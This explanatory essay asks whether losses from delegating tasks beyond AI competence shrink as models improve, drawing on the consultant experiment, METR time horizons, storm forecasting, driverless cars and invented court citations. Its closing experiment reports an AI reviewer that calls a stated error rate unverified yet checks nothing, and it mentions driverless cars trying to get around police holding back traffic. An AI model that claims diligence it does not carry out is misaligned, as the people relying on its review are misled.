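# Whether the cost of delegating beyond AI competence shrinks as models improve

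## What does it cost to hand an AI a task it cannot do?

Delegating to AI means handing a task to an AI system and using what it returns, with or without checking it first. Since AI chatbots became widely available in late 2022, people have delegated letters, spreadsheets, legal research and software to them. Sometimes the AI cannot do the task well, the person accepts the result anyway, and the mistake causes problems later, as when a budget has a wrong total or a program fails in use. People disagree about whether the cost of such mistakes will shrink as models improve, partly because they mean different things by "cost" and "shrink".

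*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) sets out an economic model in which a person with an AI system can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and use the result unchecked. Over-delegation means delegating when the person would have done better, counting all costs, by doing the task themselves or by checking more. So delegating a task that the AI often gets wrong can be sensible if mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, but delegating one that it gets right 95% of the time can be over-delegation if the other 5% is ruinous.

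"All costs" includes costs that fall on other people. In one illustration from Huang and colleagues, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the task takes 4 units of effort, a worker who delegates it and skips the check loses 1.4 units through lower accuracy but saves the 4 units, so delegating is better for the worker than doing the task by hand. The employer loses 2.6 units and gains only 1.2, because the illustration counts 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to the employer. From the employer's point of view, the worker delegates too much, even though neither has misjudged the AI.

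People often misjudge the odds that an AI can do a task, because the tasks AI does well and badly don't match the ones people find easy and hard. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner gave the example of models from the year before that got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Researchers call this uneven boundary the "jagged frontier", a name from an experiment with management consultants that also measured the cost of using AI for tasks beyond it.

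### The consultant experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors. The experiment ran in May and June 2023. A working paper came out that September, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. The consultants had reason to try hard, because the firm told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counts towards bonuses.

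Each consultant first did a task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's model, then the strongest available), or with GPT-4 plus some training in how to prompt it. Of the 758 consultants, 385 worked on tasks within GPT-4's capabilities and 373 on a task beyond them.

The inside group developed a shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that ran from brainstorming to a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher. (Summaries of the 2023 working paper often give 40% for quality; 32% is the published average.)

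The outside group had to advise the chief executive of a made-up clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how one should read it, and the case had one right answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found it, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60.0% with GPT-4 plus the training. The article's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the gap is 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups. The training seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is fairly weak (p is about 0.08).

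*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each consultant's note from 1 to 10 for clarity and persuasiveness. Notes averaged 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Among notes that recommended the wrong brand, those from the AI groups still scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher.

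The consultants with AI were also quicker, which allows a rough estimate of when using it was a mistake. The trained group saved 11.5 minutes per note but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the time saved outweighs the extra errors only if a wrong answer does less harm than losing 47 minutes. For the group with GPT-4 alone, which saved 6.8 minutes and gave 13.9 more wrong answers per hundred, the threshold is 49 minutes. A bad recommendation to a chief executive about where to invest surely does more harm than losing 50 minutes of a consultant's time, so both groups over-delegated on average. The estimate leaves out improvements in writing, but better writing is hardly a benefit when it supports the wrong brand.

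The experiment used only one task outside the boundary of GPT-4's competence, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter that this was hard to do because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable (One Useful Thing, *centaurs and cyborgs*). The fall from 84.5% to 60% therefore does not measure how often ordinary work falls outside that boundary.

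The model tested, GPT-4, is also old. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that a later version of GPT-4 scored 63.9% on a fixed set of 615 questions built on business cases, while GPT-5.4, released roughly two years afterwards, scored 87.2%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that a new model may bring any given task inside the boundary, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every finding about what AI cannot do on each new model. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the brand case, but GPT-4's successors probably no longer fail it.

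The study's design holds up much better today than the model it tested. It scored each result against ground truth, an independent and reliable answer, recorded the time people spent, and, most importantly, included a control group. Without the control group, a 60% success rate would have seemed to reflect a hard case, when in fact the tool was making skilled people worse at it.

### Four parts of the loss

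The experiment measured how often the final recommendation was wrong. It did not separate how often GPT-4's own answer was wrong from how well the consultants checked it, and a newer model could change either. To follow the cost from one model to the next, it helps to split it into four parts:

- The error rate, q, is the share of delegated tasks on which the AI's result is wrong before anyone checks it. It covers the tasks people actually delegate, which may differ a lot from the questions in a benchmark.
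- The finding time, κ (the Greek letter kappa), is the average time a checker needs to find an error that is there.
- The damage, c, is what an escaped error costs later, in the same units as working time. An escaped error is one that passes the check, or that nobody checks for, and that someone then uses.
- The checking time, t, is how long the person spends looking for errors.

Take the treasurer of a sports club who gives an AI a season's receipts and asks for the accounts. Doing the accounts by hand takes 50 minutes. The AI gets one set in five wrong, so q = 0.2. Finding a mistake takes 15 minutes on average, so κ = 15. A mistake that reaches the members' meeting costs five hours of corrections and apologies, so c = 300 minutes. The treasurer checks for 15 minutes, so t = 15. The average loss per set of accounts is then

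loss = t + q × e^(−t/κ) × c

The factor e^(−t/κ) is the chance that a mistake survives the check. It assumes that every minute of checking is equally likely to turn up a mistake not yet found, a common simplification that Huang and colleagues also use. When t equals κ, the chance is 0.37, so about 7.4% of the accounts go out with a mistake. These mistakes add an average of 22 minutes per account, and the check takes 15. The total is 37 minutes, compared with 50 by hand, so delegating makes sense.

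Small changes to these numbers reverse the answer:

- If the treasurer skips the check, the loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes. This is over-delegation, and checking would fix it.
- If q is 0.4, a 15-minute check leaves a loss of 59 minutes, but a 30-minute check brings it down to 46. Delegating is still worthwhile for a treasurer who checks for longer.
- If q is 0.4 and κ is 30 minutes, because the mistakes are better hidden, no amount of checking gets the loss below about 72 minutes. The treasurer should do the accounts by hand.

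The last case fits the warning in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that, for high-consequence tasks, the overhead of rigorous monitoring can make a human the cheaper choice. The formula leaves out the time it takes to correct a mistake once someone has found it, and it assumes that the treasurer working alone never makes one. Both correction time and human error can matter. For example, consultants without AI got the brand case wrong 15.5% of the time.

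A better model lowers q on a given task, but it does not necessarily lower κ or c. κ might fall if AI can help with the checking. This is one aim of research on scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people judge AI work correctly even when they could not do or check it unaided. The treasurer chooses t. Suppose q halves to 0.1 and the treasurer stops checking in response. Now 10% of accounts go out wrong, up from 7.4%, but the average loss falls from 37 minutes to 30 because the treasurer saves the time spent checking. So escaped errors can rise while the average loss falls, and a study that measures only one can mislead about the other.

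### Three things "the cost shrinks" can mean

The claim that the cost shrinks as models improve could mean that the loss on a given task falls, that the average loss per delegated task falls, or that the total loss across all delegated tasks falls. The loss on a given task falls if q drops and nothing else changes. The average and the total also depend on which tasks people delegate, and the total depends on how many.

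Suppose an office worker never checks the AI's work, so the expected loss on each task is the chance of a mistake times the minutes it loses (q × c). Each month the worker has 20 routine tasks, where a mistake loses 100 minutes, and 10 hard tasks, where a mistake loses 200. The old model gets 10% of the routine tasks and 60% of the hard ones wrong. The new model gets 4% and 20% wrong. A hard task takes 90 minutes by hand, but giving it to the old model would lose 120 minutes on average, so with that model the worker sensibly does the hard tasks by hand.

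| | Old model, routine tasks only | New model, routine tasks only | New model, hard tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated per month | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Loss per routine task | 10 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| Loss per hard task | (120 min if delegated) | (40 min if delegated) | 40 min |
| Average loss per delegated task | 10 min | 4 min | 16 min |
| Total loss per month | 200 min | 80 min | 480 min |

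With the new model, the worker loses 60% less time on each routine task and two thirds less on each hard one. But once the worker delegates the hard tasks as well, the average loss per delegated task rises from 10 minutes to 16, and the total more than doubles. Delegating more routine tasks can also raise the total. If the worker delegated 60 routine tasks a month with the new model, the average loss would be only 4 minutes, but the total would still rise from 200 minutes to 240.

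A worker can lose more time to delegation with a new model and still be much better off. With the old model, the worker lost 200 minutes to mistakes and spent 900 doing the hard tasks by hand, for a total of 1,100. With the new one, the same work takes 480. The worker would be over-delegating only if the hard tasks took longer to delegate than to do by hand. Suppose the new model gets half of them wrong, but the worker, impressed by its routine work, believes it gets one in five wrong. Each hard task then takes 100 minutes to delegate and 90 to do by hand. The worker over-trusts the AI, meaning that they believe its error rate is lower than it is. A calibrated user, whose belief matches the true rate, would have done the hard tasks by hand.

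### The two positions

Some people expect better models to eliminate the loss from handing AI tasks it cannot do. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick reports the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that the range of human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows quickly, so AI will eventually outdo people even at the things it is relatively bad at. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes people who expect all work to go the way of chess, where a human partner is now only a hindrance.

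The other position is that as models improve, the losses from delegating shift to harder work, where mistakes look more plausible and take longer to find. Mollick leans this way. In *On Working with Wizards*, published in One Useful Thing, he argues that the better AI gets, the harder it is to know when it is wrong. Toner says the first camp may turn out to be right, but notes that the way developers train models brings fast progress where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and slower progress in work like business strategy. The remaining failures would then be in exactly the tasks that people also struggle to check.

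Both sides can agree that q falls on any fixed task, but they differ over what people do with the improvement. Gans (2026) offers a way to quantify this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, joined by planks that sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every step is then safer, as the first position holds, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

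In the full model, the AI's value to its user depends only on its coverage (how densely the pylons stand) multiplied by the user's tolerance for error. If coverage doubles and the user moves on to work that tolerates half as much error, the user is no better protected than before. Gans takes the tolerance as given, so only data on people's behaviour can show whether they raise the stakes this fast.

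## On which tasks has the cost already fallen?

On a fixed task, better models reduce the loss from delegating by reducing the error rate, q, and on some tasks q has already fallen a long way. The longest record is for software work, because METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has given much the same set of tasks to leading models from GPT-4 onwards. METR's results can be used to estimate how q changes on a fixed task, though people usually cite them to show how fast AI is advancing.

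### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. When an AI succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than the person.

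The set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest takes a person up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates one. Each model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

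success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, not the checking time it stood for in the treasurer's formula, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is.

If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on a two-hour task 1/(1 + 2) = 33% of the time, and a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds 1/(1 + 0.2) = 83% of the time. So q on this task falls from 67% to 17%.

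METR's own fits give slopes below 1, at least for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Setting success to 80% in the formula gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), so those horizons imply a β of roughly 0.6. METR also fitted a single slope to all models, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The single-slope horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.84.

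The next table applies the formula to a two-hour task. The horizons for models up to Opus 4.5 come from the version of the task set that METR introduced in early 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | q on a two-hour task, β = 1 | q on a two-hour task, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 97% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 h | 67% | 60% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h | 50% | 50% |
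| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 27% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 14% | 25% |

In three years, the chance of failure on a two-hour software task fell from around nine in ten to between one in seven and one in four. The slope β matters more as models get better. When the chance of failure q is small, it is roughly (t/h)^β, so a tenfold increase in the horizon cuts q tenfold if β is 1 but only fourfold if β is 0.6. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, if a model usually gets a fixed task right, its q on that task halves about every five months with a β of 0.84 and every seven months with a β of 0.6.

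These are averages over tasks of the same length, and most individual tasks are well above or below them. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were.

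This helps people who repeatedly give an AI the same kind of task. The error rate on that task can be close to zero even when the average for tasks of its length is still 25%, and they can find this out by trying. But a few successes don't prove the model is reliable, because a model that fails one time in ten will still pass six attempts out of six more than half the time.

### How far to trust the curve

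On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Opus 4.6 was already near the limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its horizon. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, that horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a few long research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor.

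The direction of the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.3 times too long, its q on a two-hour task is 36% rather than 25% (with a β of 0.6). That is a big difference to someone deciding whether to delegate, but 36% is still far below GPT-4's 89%.

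Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The advance from GPT-4 to the first models with half-hour horizons was therefore smaller than it looks on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

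For everyday delegation, the curve may be least reliable on short tasks. Under the formula, a model with a long horizon should almost never fail a five-minute task, yet models do sometimes fail tasks that look trivial. METR tested how much this matters by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fitted the data, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Those figures imply a slope (β) close to 1, so occasional failures on easy tasks explain much of why METR's slope for Opus 4.6 is as low as 0.6.

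Even rare failures add to the loss, since a person who delegates twenty short tasks a day will see a failure about once a week if one task in a hundred fails. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The data therefore show that high failure rates fall quickly, but give much less evidence of how quickly a rate of one or two per cent falls further.

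METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with instructions that make clear what counts as success, and the people METR timed knew little about the project beforehand, like new hires. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

### The latest scores

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the old set, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

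If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours with a β of 0.6, or nearly 8 hours with 0.84. On the two-hour task, q would be 14% or 7%, respectively. This is a rough guess, because METR changed the tasks and the slope may have changed too, but it continues the table in the expected direction.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. This reasoning test puts the AI in small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, where it has to work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Later that year OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. In November a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models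 and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The standard setup makes the fairer comparison with March, and the score on it rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. Both setups used the same model, so the 30-point gap between them came from the surrounding software. Someone who delegates a task gets the error rate of the whole system they use, which may be much higher than the best published score suggests.

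### Storms and driverless cars

Benchmarks don't measure what happens when people rely on the result. AI hurricane forecasting offers good evidence on this, because forecasters can check each prediction against the storm within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, and that the center ranks it among its best tools.

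In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted storm strength about as well.

Lowry compared the AI alone with official forecasters, who can consult the AI before they write their forecasts, and the AI alone predicted storm paths better. The forecasters seem to have lost some accuracy by departing from the AI, whereas skilled people in the consultant experiment lost accuracy by following it. If the result holds up over more than part of one season, forecasters delegate too little of their storm-path prediction to AI.

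Driving is a harder test, because a passenger in a driverless taxi hands over the whole task and can't really check it. The loss per trip is then q × c, the chance of a mistake times its cost. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, and it compares the cars with people, not with earlier versions of the software. It is still strong evidence that delegating this task, unchecked, now leads to fewer injuries than human driving.

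On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

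Most human drivers would stop for a police car blocking the road, so this looks like another case of the jagged frontier, where the error rate is very low overall but high in an unusual situation. The failure would not have shown up in the injury figures, since nobody was injured. But it was visible as soon as it happened, and the regulator could withdraw permission for freeways while still allowing city driving. Losses stay small when people can find and stop them this quickly, even if the software takes longer to fix.

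### Invented court citations

Invented citations ought to be among the easiest errors to get rid of. When asked for legal precedents, an AI sometimes makes up a case with a plausible name and reference, but anyone can catch the error by looking the case up. The damage can be serious, and lawyers have had plenty of warning. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

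Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

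The quarterly counts fell during 2026, and they are more useful than a running total, which can only go up. Robert gives 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the earlier growth came from more use of AI and how much from courts and Charlotin getting better at spotting fake citations, but there are signs of both. Use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. They aren't typical of the people in the database, though, because most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The database covers only cases where a court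 wrote about the problem, and beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's warning that the number of fake citations is "necessarily wider". The count therefore rises when judges and opposing lawyers look harder, even if the number of fakes stays the same.

Part of the growth comes from cases found late. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. If Charlotin assigns each case to the quarter of the decision, he found about 230 of the older cases, or about 25%, after 2025 ended.

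The same delay makes the recent fall less certain. Late additions will raise the counts for the latest quarters more than for earlier ones, and 25% more cases in the third quarter would erase its 19% drop from the first. Judges may also be writing about fake citations less often now that they are no longer new. But AI use kept growing in 2026 and courts were more alert, which should both have raised the count. A lower error rate probably explains at least part of the fall, though lawyers who have read about the sanctions may also be checking more.

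Invented citations show the difference between the loss on a given task and the total loss. The chance that an AI invents a given citation has presumably fallen since 2023, yet the number of court decisions about invented citations rose steeply until the end of 2025, probably in part because many more people were asking for citations. Some still reach the courts more because people don't check them than because of the models. Even if q is only 1%, a person who never checks citations will eventually cite a fake case in a filing.

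### Fast, independent answers

A program scores the work in METR's tests, and the environment scores it in ARC-AGI-3. Storm forecasts can be checked against the storms' actual paths, and injury crashes are hard to miss. In all four cases the ground truth is available soon and depends on neither the AI nor the person who delegated the task.

Developers can use such answers to train errors away through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This helps explain the fast progress in mathematics and code that Toner described. Users can also learn the real error rate from them and stop delegating where it is high, as California did with freeways. Models lagged on the tasks in METR's November update that called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design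 new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

Court records also provide ground truth, but somebody has to check them. If the person filing a document doesn't, the other side or the judge may do it later, when the mistake does more damage. The consultants in the brand case were worse off because only the researchers had the right answer. Current models may well get that case right, but a chief executive making a real decision would still have no known right answer to check the advice against.

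## Does a better model mean fewer errors get past a careful checker?

Without a quick, independent answer to compare against, somebody has to look for the AI's errors and choose how long to look. The treasurer in the earlier example checked the accounts for 15 minutes, but could have chosen to spend more or less time. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes but also justifies a shorter check, so the number of mistakes the checker misses could rise or fall.

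Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out which effect is larger for a simple kind of checking. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who works on AI software and prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The algebra is short enough for readers to check themselves.

### When to stop checking

The method comes from search theory, which began when the US Navy needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines in the Second World War, according to *On the true detection probability...* (2023). The mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that if a searcher looks steadily, with no idea where the target is, the chance of not having found it yet decays exponentially, which is where the factor e^(−t/κ) in the treasurer's formula comes from. Lijo adds R, the time it takes to repair an error once the checker has found it:

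loss = t + q × (1 − e^(−t/κ)) × R + q × e^(−t/κ) × c

The first term is the checking time, the second is the repair of errors found, and the third is the damage from errors that escape. The damage c is larger than R, because otherwise nobody would look for errors.

Now consider making the check one minute longer. The extra minute costs one minute. It finds an error with probability of about p/κ, where p is the chance that the check so far has left an error in the work, and finding that error saves c − R. The extra minute is worth it as long as p × (c − R)/κ is more than 1, so a careful checker stops when p has fallen to κ/(c − R). Lijo calls this threshold q† ("q-dagger"). Before the check, p equals the error rate q, and checking shrinks it by the factor e^(−t/κ), which gives the best checking time:

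t = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If q is already below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, and the person should use the result unchecked.

The threshold q† depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do, but not on how often the AI makes them. A careful checker lets errors through at the rate q† whether the AI is wrong 10% or 50% of the time, because they check the less reliable AI's work for longer.

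### A model that is ten times more accurate

Lijo's example has a finding time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and damage of 600 minutes. The threshold q† is then 5/590, about 0.85%. The table shows how many minutes a careful checker loses on each task.

| Error rate (q) | Checking | Repair | Damage | Total loss | Escaped errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 25.8 | 8.5 |
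| 10% | 12.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the checker saves about 12 minutes per task, but just as many errors escape. This is because the check catches 92% of the weaker AI's errors but 15% of the better one's. The loss falls throughout, as the first camp expects of a fixed task, but the people who receive the work see no improvement in its quality until the error rate drops below 0.85%.

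How soon that happens depends on the stakes. If a mistake wastes one hour instead of ten, q† is 10%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time is then not worth checking, and any further improvement means fewer mistakes, so better models may already be reducing errors on low-stakes work. If a mistake wastes 100 hours, q† is about 0.08%. On such high-stakes work, better models mostly reduce the amount of checking until the AI is extremely reliable, and only then reduce errors.

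Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality. Suppose the AI is still wrong 10% of the time, but it links every figure to its source, which cuts the time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1. The loss falls to 6.1 minutes, almost as low as with an AI that makes a tenth of the errors. Only 1.7 errors per 1,000 tasks get past the checker, instead of 8.5.

### The price of over-trust

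All this assumes the checker knows the error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the checker believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The checker then spends less than a minute checking instead of 12, and errors get past the checker on 8.5% of tasks instead of 0.85%. The total loss is 51.8 minutes per task rather than 18.3. Anyone who timed the work would see only that it got about 12 minutes faster.

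Lijo derives a general formula for the extra loss when a person believes the error rate is m times lower than it is:

extra loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The over-trusting checker saves κ × ln m minutes of checking but loses κ × (m − 1) minutes to the extra errors that escape. With κ = 5 and m = 10, that is 11.5 minutes saved and 45 lost, a net loss of 33.5. The formula holds as long as the checker does at least a little checking. A checker who instead believes the error rate is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. Someone unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking more.

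A checker who trusts a better model too much can lose more time than with a worse one, even on the same task. If the error rate falls from 30% to 10% but an impressed checker's estimate of it falls from 30% to 1%, the time lost doubles from 25.8 to 51.8 minutes. But if the true rate is 1% and the checker believes it is 0.1%, over-trust adds only about four seconds, because a calibrated checker would hardly check either. So if a model keeps improving on a fixed task, over-trust eventually does almost no harm.

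To be 95% confident that the error rate on a kind of task is below 0.85%, a person needs to check 352 results thoroughly and find no errors. The number needed is about 3/q†, so it grows with the stakes. A new model may be better or worse on that task, so the evidence from the old one doesn't simply carry over.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this by having one AI model check drafts written by another. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The figures came from quarterly filings newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not have memorised them. Some drafts contained a single planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped.

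The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours lost. A full check took 27 minutes by this count, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. A separate program scored every finished brief.

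When the instructions gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose roughly with its logarithm. But individual reviews didn't follow the formula, because in 96% of them the checker looked up either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. This wasn't quite the best policy, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

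To test over-trust, Lijo planted errors in 30% of 40 drafts. When the instructions gave the true error rate, every review included some lookups and no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews included no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values given in the instructions, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. In another 40 reviews, the instructions said to treat the stated error rate as unverified. In 26 of these, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

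The reviewer seems to have had no trouble recognising errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews that included looking up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that escaped came from reviews that included no such lookup. In this setting, over-trust did harm only by reducing checking.

The experiment tested one reviewer model on one kind of task, with the costs written into the model's instructions. It did not test people, who may not know what a mistake costs and who get bored or tired. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run, but in the project's own repository rather than an outside registry. The errors were artificial. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the planned test of the reviewer on natural errors was not possible. Having an AI check those drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief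 alone, with no gain in accuracy.

The experiment did not test whether the number of errors that get past the reviewer stays level as models improve. Nine lookups were enough to find every planted error, so none got past the reviewer when the whole brief was checked.

### Other ways of finding errors

The result changes when the reviewer can complete the check. Suppose a reviewer checks either everything or nothing, and the time figures are those from the experiment. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses 30 on average, so the reviewer checks and catches every error. If the AI improves to 4%, skipping the check loses only 24 minutes on average, so the reviewer stops checking, and 4% of briefs go out with a wrong figure. With the better model, the reviewer loses less time overall but more errors get through.

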